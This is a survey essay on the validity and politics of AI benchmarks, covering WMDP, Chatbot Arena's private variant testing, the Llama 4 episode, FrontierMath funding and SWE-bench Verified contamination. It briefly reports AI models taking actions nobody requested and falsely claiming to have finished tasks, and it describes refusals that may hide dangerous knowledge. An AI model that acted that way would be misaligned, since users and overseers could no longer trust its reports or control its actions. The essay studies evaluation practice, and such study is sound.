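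WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, shows why even a clear statistical result needs interpretation. Ai2 found that models with stronger general reasoning got lower safety scores on it, because a model is scored as safe when it doesn't give the dangerous answer. A model may not know the answer, or it may refuse to give it. Desai and colleagues put 1,000 WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 666 of them, and they counted the refusals as wrong answers. Someone who got around the refusals might find that the model knew much more than its score implied.

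### Stable rankings as a defence of benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but thinks benchmarks have worked anyway. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the scores.

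His best evidence comes from image recognition. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but models usually rank in the same order on both. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, largely match those on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the important model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A researcher choosing between two designs could therefore rely on ImageNet without knowing whether it measured "vision".

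This defence is compatible with Desai and colleagues' findings on capability. If reasoning, knowledge and comprehension tests all rank models in roughly the same order, none of them is a good measure of its own concept, but any of them can show which model is generally better. For safety, the defence fails on the same evidence, because the rankings change from one benchmark to another. A developer who improves a model's rank on one bias benchmark has little assurance that it will rank higher on another.

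Hardt himself gives reasons why rankings have become less dependable. In the ImageNet era, every model trained on the same data, but language models train on web text that may include material similar to the test. A worse model can then rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Combining many tasks into one ranking also has the same problems as combining votes in an election. Once models are as good as the model that judges them, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias saves at most half of the human labels researchers would otherwise need.

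### Sound results that don't join up

Even a stable ranking may not support the decision someone wants to base on it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks when a result is projectible, meaning it supports a conclusion about cases nobody has observed yet. Evidence for using an AI system usually forms a chain of inferences. For example, a benchmark score might support a claim about a model's drafts, and another study might support a claim about how people correct drafts. Reynolds argues that each inference can be sound even when the conclusion drawn from combining them is not.

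Evidence about separate parts of a task can leave another part untested. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant texts are supplied, and lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a research tool built on it. A law firm might conclude that the checked memos will be reliable. But if the tool fails to find an important case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the memos will be defective. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers checked only for invented citations. Reynolds cites a similar real case. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

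To find such gaps, Reynolds suggests describing each study by its object, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period. If the end of one link differs from the start of the next in any of these, someone has to supply evidence that the difference doesn't matter. This check wouldn't catch every failure, because two studies can match on all five and still not combine. Reynolds expresses the reason in a formula:

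P(Z | B) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

B is the benchmark score, D is the state of the draft and Z is the state of the finished work. The first term on the right allows the success of the review to depend on the benchmark score as well as on the draft. A study that measures only how often reviewers fix defects in general isn't enough to estimate that term.

Assuming that reviewers catch the same share of every system's defects can reverse a ranking. Suppose a low-scoring system produces 45 defects per 100 drafts, mostly invented citations, and reviewers catch 44 of them. A high-scoring system produces 5 defects per 100 drafts, mostly missing cases, and reviewers catch 1. Overall, reviewers catch 45 of 50 defects, or 90%. Applying that average to both systems predicts 4.5 remaining defects for the low-scoring system and 0.5 for the high-scoring one. The true figures are 1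 and 4, so the system with the better benchmark score leaves more defects in the finished work.

Hardt and Reynolds don't directly contradict each other. Hardt explains how benchmarks helped researchers improve models, and in this example the high-scoring system does write better drafts. Reynolds's objection applies when a buyer uses the same ranking to choose a system for a whole workflow. Reynolds concedes that existing theories of validity can accommodate this objection, and mainly offers a method for checking. The practical advice for a firm may be to skip the chain, sample its own requests and count the defects in the finished memos. That would show whether the system suits the firm, but not whether the model can reason about law.

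### What correlations cannot show about values

The statistical methods above can't detect a fault that all the benchmarks share, such as leaving out abuse in Hindi. Correlations also don't reflect how high or low the scores are. If three models answer 40%, 50% and 60% of harmful requests on one benchmark and 4%, 5% and 6% on another, the rank correlation is 1. Whether a model that answers 4% is safe enough to release depends on the harm those answers could do.

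A low correlation can also come from a disagreement about values. In DecodingTrust-Fair, one of the bias benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' study, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender. A model scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. This may lower the scores of models whose predictions reflect real inequality, which could explain why the benchmark correlates more strongly with knowledge tests than with other bias tests. Another benchmark in the same group gives higher scores to models that treat people differently where the context calls for it. The two benchmarks are based on different ideas of fairness, and testing more models wouldn't show which idea is right.

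Nor can the negative correlation between refusal and over-refusal show how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer.

Removing items to make a benchmark more statistically coherent can also involve a value choice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses item response models to shorten benchmarks, and a designer who wanted HarmBench to measure one thing might use them to remove the items that fit worst. Its 100 copyright items would be obvious candidates. Suppose model A refuses 90% of the other 300 requests and 30% of the copyright requests, while model B refuses 80% of both. B leads by 80% to 75% with the copyright items, and A leads by 90% to 80% without them. A more coherent scale doesn't justify excluding authors and musicians from the people a safety benchmark should protect.

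## Who builds, funds and selects benchmarks

Dropping HarmBench's copyright items can change which model leads, but this matters only if people pay attention to HarmBench. Power over benchmarks includes the power to create a test, to make it a standard that others feel they have to meet, and to choose which results the public sees. A small university group can do the first, but AI companies and leaderboard operators largely control the other two.

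### What companies put in their announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied how 11 developers announced 139 model releases in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the non-profit Ai2. They highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were highlighted by only one developer and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time (0.468²).

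This freedom to choose can make either of two equally good models look better than the other. Suppose chance decides which model scores higher on each of 20 benchmarks. Each developer can expect to win about ten, and can announce only those. Developers also have innocent reasons to report different benchmarks, since a model that makes videos needs different tests from one that writes code.

Companies also write many of the tests. Of the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% worked in industry, 39.0% in academia, 10.1% at non-profits and 0.4% in government. For benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3%. Because these are shares of authors, not of benchmarks, one project with hundreds of authors, such as Humanity's Last Exam, can shift them noticeably. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

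Baack and colleagues see a decline in independent benchmarks, partly because 52.8% of the 36 benchmarks that companies built themselves dated from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks. But a single year of announcements can't establish a trend. Companies' own tests would probably look newer in any year, because a company can report its test as soon as it is finished, while an outsider's test takes time to become known.

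### General knowledge, mostly from some subjects

About three quarters of the announcements highlighted at least one of five benchmarks that Baack and colleagues class as tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The stated aims are broad, but the subjects are less so:

| Benchmark | Stated aim | Largest subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | To support experiments on supervising AI when experts struggle to check its answers | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% |
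| MMMU | To test college-level knowledge and reasoning with images and text | Engineering 26%, science 23%, medicine 17% |
| MMLU-Pro | To add harder, more reasoning-focused questions to MMLU | Mathematics 11%, physics 11%, chemistry 9%, law 9% |
| MMLU | To measure knowledge across many subjects | Science, technology and mathematics 33%, humanities 23%, social sciences 21% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | To test knowledge at the scientific frontier with closed-ended questions | Mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computing 10% |

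Baack and colleagues say that such benchmarks mostly test science, technology and mathematics. This is clearly true of GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. But in their pooled set of questions from all five benchmarks, science makes up 30.4% and technology and engineering 11.6%, so these subjects exceed half only if health and medicine (11.5%) are included. Art and design make up 3.1%.

All five distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. MMMU and MMLU-Pro say they aim to track progress towards "Expert AGI", a level of artificial general intelligence at which a system matches the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Neither establishes which tasks would be enough to show this. Humanity's Last Exam is more careful, and warns that a high score alone would not suggest artificial general intelligence.

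### Whether the scores are marketing

Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks companies highlight in announcements currently work more as "flexible narrative devices" that help companies position themselves in the market than as standardised measuring tools. Their best evidence is that companies label the same test differently. LiveCodeBench's designers describe it as a test of coding, but companies presented it that way in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others, they called it a test of reasoning or of agents, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Calling a programming test a test of reasoning is defensible, but cost-efficient intelligence is a selling point that the designers did not set out to measure.

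Criticism also seems to have had little effect on which benchmarks companies chose. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly conflicted with the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after this report. However, the criticism covered only a minority of the questions, so a company could reasonably have kept using the rest.

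Baack and colleagues found no benchmark of bias, harm or resistance to attack in any announcement. They didn't examine the longer technical documents where companies usually report safety tests, so the finding shows only what companies advertise.

Baack and colleagues' data show that product announcements are a poor basis for comparing models, and that companies adjust the names of benchmarks to suit their marketing message. Some marketing is unsurprising in a product announcement. Showing that companies select scores to mislead would require evidence about the results they obtained but didn't publish. If those were systematically worse than the published ones, the case would be strong, but Baack and colleagues had no access to them. They also didn't test any models, so they can't show that the highlighted scores are poor indicators of real performance.

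### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Orr and Kang (2024) compare benchmarking to a sport. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, use the comparison to point out that rule-makers, officials and institutions decide what counts as a win, while competitors play on terms they didn't set. The comparison fits Chatbot Arena well because its operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), writes the rules, decides how often each model appears and publishes the ranking.

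In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena using data on 2 million battles (votes between two answers) and 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the audit after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few battles. They disclose this interest, and much of their data is public.

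*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that some developers were testing several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names. It identified 27 variants from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. A developer could compare the variants' scores, release the variant it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

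Developers also received unequal shares of the leaderboard's data. They can often collect the questions that users send to their models and use them for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of this data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the small company Reka.

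To see whether such data helps, the team trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. GPT-4o then chose between each version's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the training examples, and 49.9% at 70%. MMLU scores fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% at 30% and 65.9% at 70%. Training on Arena data therefore seems to have made the model better at Arena's kind of question without making it more knowledgeable.

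### Why the best of many scores is too high

Choosing the best of several scores raises the expected result even when the models are identical. Suppose a developer submits four copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and the votes give them 1191, 1196, 1202 and 1211. The scores average 1200, but the developer can publish 1211. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two copies will be about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 27 about 20.

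Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points around 1200, and the measurement error still has a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4, and the best of 27 will score about 45 points above average. Of this gain, 20²/(20² + 10²) = 80%, or 36 points, reflects a variant that really wins more votes. The other 9 points are luck, and would disappear if the developer tested the chosen variant again with enough new votes.

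Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although they report about 100 points from ten variants in a summary in the same paper. If the measured scores are normally distributed, the 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the result depends heavily on how much the simulated variants differ.

They also ran a small test on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

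### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings. It estimates the gain from selection at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation does not separate real differences between variants from luck, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

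LMArena is probably right about how much luck can inflate a score. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 identical copies should be about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. But new votes correct the error slowly. If the leaderboard pools old and new votes equally, an 11-point error is still about 5.5 points after another 3,000 votes, and news outlets may already have reported the early ranking.

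LMArena also objects that the scores of the two identical copies have overlapping margins of error. This overlap supports Singh and colleagues' argument, because a developer who can choose between two scores that differ only by chance will publish the higher one.

One disagreement over data is mostly about how to define an open model. LMArena says open models' share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributes to its critics. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open models, whose developers release more than the weights, and 29.7% for open-weight models. These add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

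LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that training on Arena data would more than double a model's win rate on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena's questions.

LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Equal permission does little for a developer who doesn't know that others are testing 27 variants or can't afford to build that many. LMArena promised to state the permission explicitly in a later policy, which suggests that the old one was not clear enough.

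The remaining dispute is about what the leaderboard should reward. The Decoder quotes the operator as calling it a "positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This is reasonable if the score is presented only as a measure of what Arena's users like. But selecting the best of 27 variants by users' votes could favour friendly or confident answers over correct ones, and new votes from the same kind of user wouldn't reveal this bias.

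### What changed in the rules

LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a new "preliminary" tag from 18 September 2025. It marks the score of any model that was anonymous during testing and later released, until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as updated on 30 April, meets some of the critics' demands but not the main one:

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
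|---|---|
| Permanent publication of every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer receives private results, and it can withdraw an unreleased model |
| A strict public limit, such as three variants at a time | No fixed number; any developer may test several, subject to capacity |
| Equal rates of removal for proprietary and open models | Examples of reasons for retiring a model, but no equal rates |
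| More battles for models whose rank is uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| A full list of retired models | A public list |

The preliminary tag addresses scores inflated by luck, as long as readers notice it, but not the advantage developers get from repeated private feedback. Arena still shares conversation data from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. The policy also sets the minimum for a stable rating at 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes each, the top-rated of 50 identical copies of a model would have a rating about 25 points too high before any new votes came in.

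Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now sells detailed evaluations to AI labs and other companies. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that it reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after these sales began. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI as users of the evaluations. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). These reports don't show that customers get better rankings, and members of the public still cast the votes. But Arena now earns money from labs whose models it ranks, and it controls how often models appear and when they are retired.

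IT之家 also reports that Arena has added an alignment ranking. It is based on whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the early results, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. These behaviours are sensible to test, but calling the result an alignment ranking could lead people to think alignment means the three behaviours one company chose.

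### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, an experimental version of its Maverick model ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the version Meta released to the public lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. Meta had labelled the high-scoring version experimental, but many people assumed it was the same as the public one.

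LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to update its policies. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in a later interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

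Selecting the best of 27 variants inflates a score through luck and repeated attempts, even when users get the model that earned it. The Llama 4 score came from a model that users couldn't get, so more votes would have made the score more precise without making it apply to the released model. Arena's 2026 policy partly addresses these problems. A developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the two differ.

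### Benchmarking as a form of oppression

Branford and Kraft treat cases like these as symptoms of a wider injustice. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used "oppression" for social processes that routinely limit some groups' ability to develop and express themselves, whether or not anyone intends it. They find four of Young's five forms of oppression in benchmarking, all except violence. Evidence supports some of their premises, while others depend on a resemblance to Young's original cases.

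| Young's term | Claim about benchmarking | Premise with evidence | Step argued by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: one group gains from another's labour | Many people's work raises scores, and rich companies collect most of the benefit | Arena passes data from unpaid users to developers | Researchers who pursue a benchmark are like exploited workers |
| Marginalisation: exclusion from useful participation | Poorer labs and work on neglected languages lose recognition | Popular question-answering benchmarks are almost all in English | Being overlooked as a researcher is like being shut out of work |
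| Powerlessness: taking part without authority | Users and researchers have to accept standards that they can't change | A few companies choose the scores in major announcements | Skilled researchers are like workers who only take orders |
| Cultural imperialism: one group's outlook becomes the norm | Western and corporate standards pass as neutral | Popular datasets overrepresent men and Western places | A technical standard acts like a dominant culture |

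The analogy is weakest for powerlessness. Young contrasted professionals, who have authority and respect, with workers who have neither. Branford and Kraft admit that AI researchers look like professionals, but argue that those who refuse to compete on popular benchmarks risk their careers and may find that nobody recognises their work as progress. This constraint is real but much milder than what Young described. The low-paid annotators who label benchmark data fit her description far better, and the argument would be stronger if it focused on them.

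Branford and Kraft argue that if benchmarks reward only knowledge of the West, developers have no reason to pay for data from elsewhere, and their models become biased. This incentive is plausible, but they don't measure it, and developers have other incentives too. For example, a company that wants customers in Indonesia has a reason to collect Indonesian data regardless of benchmarks. Branford and Kraft also say that the most popular benchmarks increasingly come from well-funded labs. They cite Baack and colleagues among others, but the Baack study covers only one year of announcements.

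Even with better evidence, calling these disadvantages an injustice would require a moral argument. A small lab has a complaint about fairness if it ranks low because nobody told it about private testing, but not if it lost the competition because its model is worse. Branford and Kraft include both kinds of disadvantage in their account, and they also argue that the competition itself is too narrow. Accepting that argument means agreeing that researchers with other aims are entitled to more say in what counts as progress.

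### Whether powerful actors could prevent it

Branford and Kraft apply the philosopher Maeve McKeown's distinction between three kinds of structural injustice to benchmarking. Such injustice is pure if it results from many people acting acceptably and nobody has the power to change it, avoidable if powerful agents could change it but don't, and deliberate if they maintain it for their own gain. McKeown's example of an avoidable injustice is homelessness in rich countries. Branford and Kraft consider benchmarking avoidable too, because most researchers mean well but large companies have the means to reform the system. They cite OpenAI's initially undisclosed funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as one example of a company using benchmarks for its own ends.

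Arena's new rules suggest that a benchmark operator can change some practices without waiting for the rest of the field. Arena's operator was able to tag scores and list retired models this way, so it could presumably publish private results too. A single company is less likely to change the competition over benchmark scores. If it stopped reporting its scores, it might lose customers to its rivals without changing how they compete. Several companies would have to act together, or a regulator would have to make them.

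Defenders of benchmarks can reply that open tests help outsiders. An unknown team can use a score to prove that its model is good, whereas without public tests buyers would rely more on famous names. Baack and colleagues' sample includes Chinese developers and a non-profit alongside the large American companies, and Hardt defends benchmarks on their record of identifying better designs. Branford and Kraft answer that anyone may enter, but only rich companies can turn a small improvement into a widely used product. This is true, but money and market power would cause the same problem without benchmarks. Their better point is that an open test helps only those who accept what it measures, because a team that thinks the test rewards the wrong thing can't prove this by scoring well on it.

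Another reply is that shared standards require some concentration. If every community used its own test, nobody could compare models across them. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some agreed methods, but they want local evaluations that affected people can debate and contest, and they doubt that voting between two answers gives people enough say. Baack and colleagues complain of the opposite problem, too many benchmarks and too little comparison. Both complaints can be true, because a few companies can control which results get attention while each reports results on different tests. A common benchmark would address the fragmentation, but it would spread power only if the competing companies didn't control its questions, its rules or the publication of its results. Someone would still have to pay for it, and those companies have the most money and the most obvious reason to offer.

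## Secrecy about test items, funding and results

When an AI company pays for a benchmark, readers need to know what it got in return. Designers and developers can keep four kinds of information secret, and the effects of secrecy differ for each.

| What stays secret | Who doesn't know | What secrecy protects | What others can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items and answers | Developers, and usually the public | The test's value for models that haven't seen it | Whether the questions fit the construct and the answers are right |
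| Scoring procedure | Developers and readers | The test, from developers who would train for the rubric | Whether the scoring is fair, and whether it has changed |
| Funding and access | Readers, and sometimes the people who write the items | The funder's plans and reputation | Whether one developer had an advantage |
| Unfavourable results | Buyers, rivals and regulators | The developer's reputation | Whether the published scores are typical |

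Keeping test items secret can make a score more trustworthy, but keeping funding or results secret only makes it harder to interpret. Secrecy about scoring can have either effect. It stops developers from training for the rubric, but when Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without announcing it, old and new toxicity scores could no longer be compared.

Readers also need to know how the designers selected the items. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the designers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models got wrong, which favours any newer model. Suppose models A and B can each solve 500 of 1,000 tasks, with 250 in common. If the designer keeps only the 500 that B fails, A scores 50% and B scores 0%, although they are equally good.

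### How publication weakens a test

Language models learn from text collected across the web, so a published benchmark can end up in the training data of later models. This contamination can happen without anyone cheating, because copies of the items spread through papers, code and forum posts. A developer who removes the original file may still miss a paraphrase. Memorized answers then inflate the model's score.

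Contamination affects some models more than others, so it can also change rankings. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 13% on new GSM8K-style problems for models in the Phi and Mistral families. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and other research in which the effect grew with model size. A large model could therefore beat a small one partly because it has memorized more of the test.

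Publishing test items also lets outsiders find mistakes in them. Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same number of errors on the original GSM8K, but on a version in which researchers had corrected the faulty items, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified suffered from both contamination and faulty marking. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model's fix must pass tests that the model can't see. To create the Verified version in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500.

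In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

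- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the problem description, so a working fix with another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

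The audit covered tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved every other task and failed those 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

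OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out anything they had memorized. For the strongest cases, a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires an unstated name, a capable model that has never seen the task fails, while a model that remembers the original fix passes, so such tasks measure memory more than skill. OpenAI's examples show that contamination exists, but OpenAI gives no overall rate, so they do not show how many points it adds.

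OpenAI recommends the public part of SWE-bench Pro until better tests exist. The same questioning found some contamination there, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The public tasks could still leak into later models in the same way.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI kept the difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath unpublished to avoid contamination. Leading models solved less than 2% of them when Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, dated the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

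OpenAI's connection to FrontierMath attracted wider attention in January 2025 through a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that an Epoch contractor wrote the post. According to the post, mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to keep the problems secret, and many didn't know about OpenAI's role. Some commenters objected that contributors had expected to help detect dangerous capabilities and had instead helped OpenAI develop them.

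Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has all the questions, and all the solutions except those to 50 held-out problems. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only later, before the o3 announcement.

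Epoch's statements about what contributors knew don't quite match. In a reply to the post, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said it had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab but hadn't named the lab. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) says that contributors who explicitly asked did learn about OpenAI's funding. Epoch admits that it should have told everyone, and that its contract allowed it to say the sponsor was an AI company.

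According to The Decoder, Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. Commenters wanted the promise in writing, and one contributor asked how anyone could check it. Without breaking the promise, a team could still test every experimental version of a model on FrontierMath and keep the changes that raised the score.

### What OpenAI's access did to the scores

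Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm o3's 25% score when OpenAI announced it, because the held-out set wasn't ready. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that he believed the score was legitimate but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch published the results of such a test in April 2025, and that o3 scored about 10%.

The gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, because Epoch may have used a different setup or version of o3 (Gülen, 2025). OpenAI's chief research officer had said that the higher score required "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. OpenAI's original results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

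Comparing a model's scores on problems OpenAI could and couldn't see gives better evidence. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for two parts of the benchmark. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions OpenAI lacked. On the harder Tier 4, it solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 OpenAI couldn't. Epoch considered neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a similar result earlier. Five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were ones OpenAI couldn't see.

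These results give no clear sign that the models had memorised solutions, but they don't rule out a modest advantage. The 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the comparison assumes that the held-out problems are about as hard as the others. If frequent testing on FrontierMath helped OpenAI improve its models' mathematics in general, the comparison wouldn't show it, because scores would rise on both sets of problems, but rivals wouldn't have had the same help.

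Epoch AI acknowledged in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' scores. Epoch promised to own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and name funders from the start. Its FrontierMath pages now disclose OpenAI's support.

### Where FrontierMath stands now

Keeping the problems secret also made their errors harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. All but a few of the 350 were private. Publication doesn't guarantee quick corrections either, since SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI's audit.

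Tier 4 is now too easy to distinguish the best models. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version, which would be 40 of its 41 private problems. If Epoch kept the same division, at least 13 of the 41 should still be problems that OpenAI couldn't see. The model must have solved at least 12 of those 13, so access to solutions can't explain its score.

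Epoch has since turned to problems that nobody has solved, which have no answers to leak. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes one such benchmark, from which Epoch removes each problem once a person or an AI solves it. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* asks models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The models have a budget of $300 per problem and write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. But this approach works only where a computer can recognise a correct answer that no person has found, which rules out most questions about health or law. It also involves a value choice, because Bloom selected the conjectures partly for their mathematical interest.

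### Public and private test sets

Most designers have to use questions with known answers, so many publish some items to show developers what the test is like and keep the rest private. But private items become less secure each time someone uses them, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), this is why the organisers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, tested o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their most secret puzzles.

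A private set may also measure something different from the public one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored this in a simulated market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, and other actors such as funders and a regulator. Each developer's model has six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. Its benchmark score is a weighted sum of these plus noise, and its customers' satisfaction is a sum of the same abilities with different weights. Over 40 monthly rounds, developers invest in the abilities they think benchmarks and customers reward. Language models made the main strategic decisions in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others.

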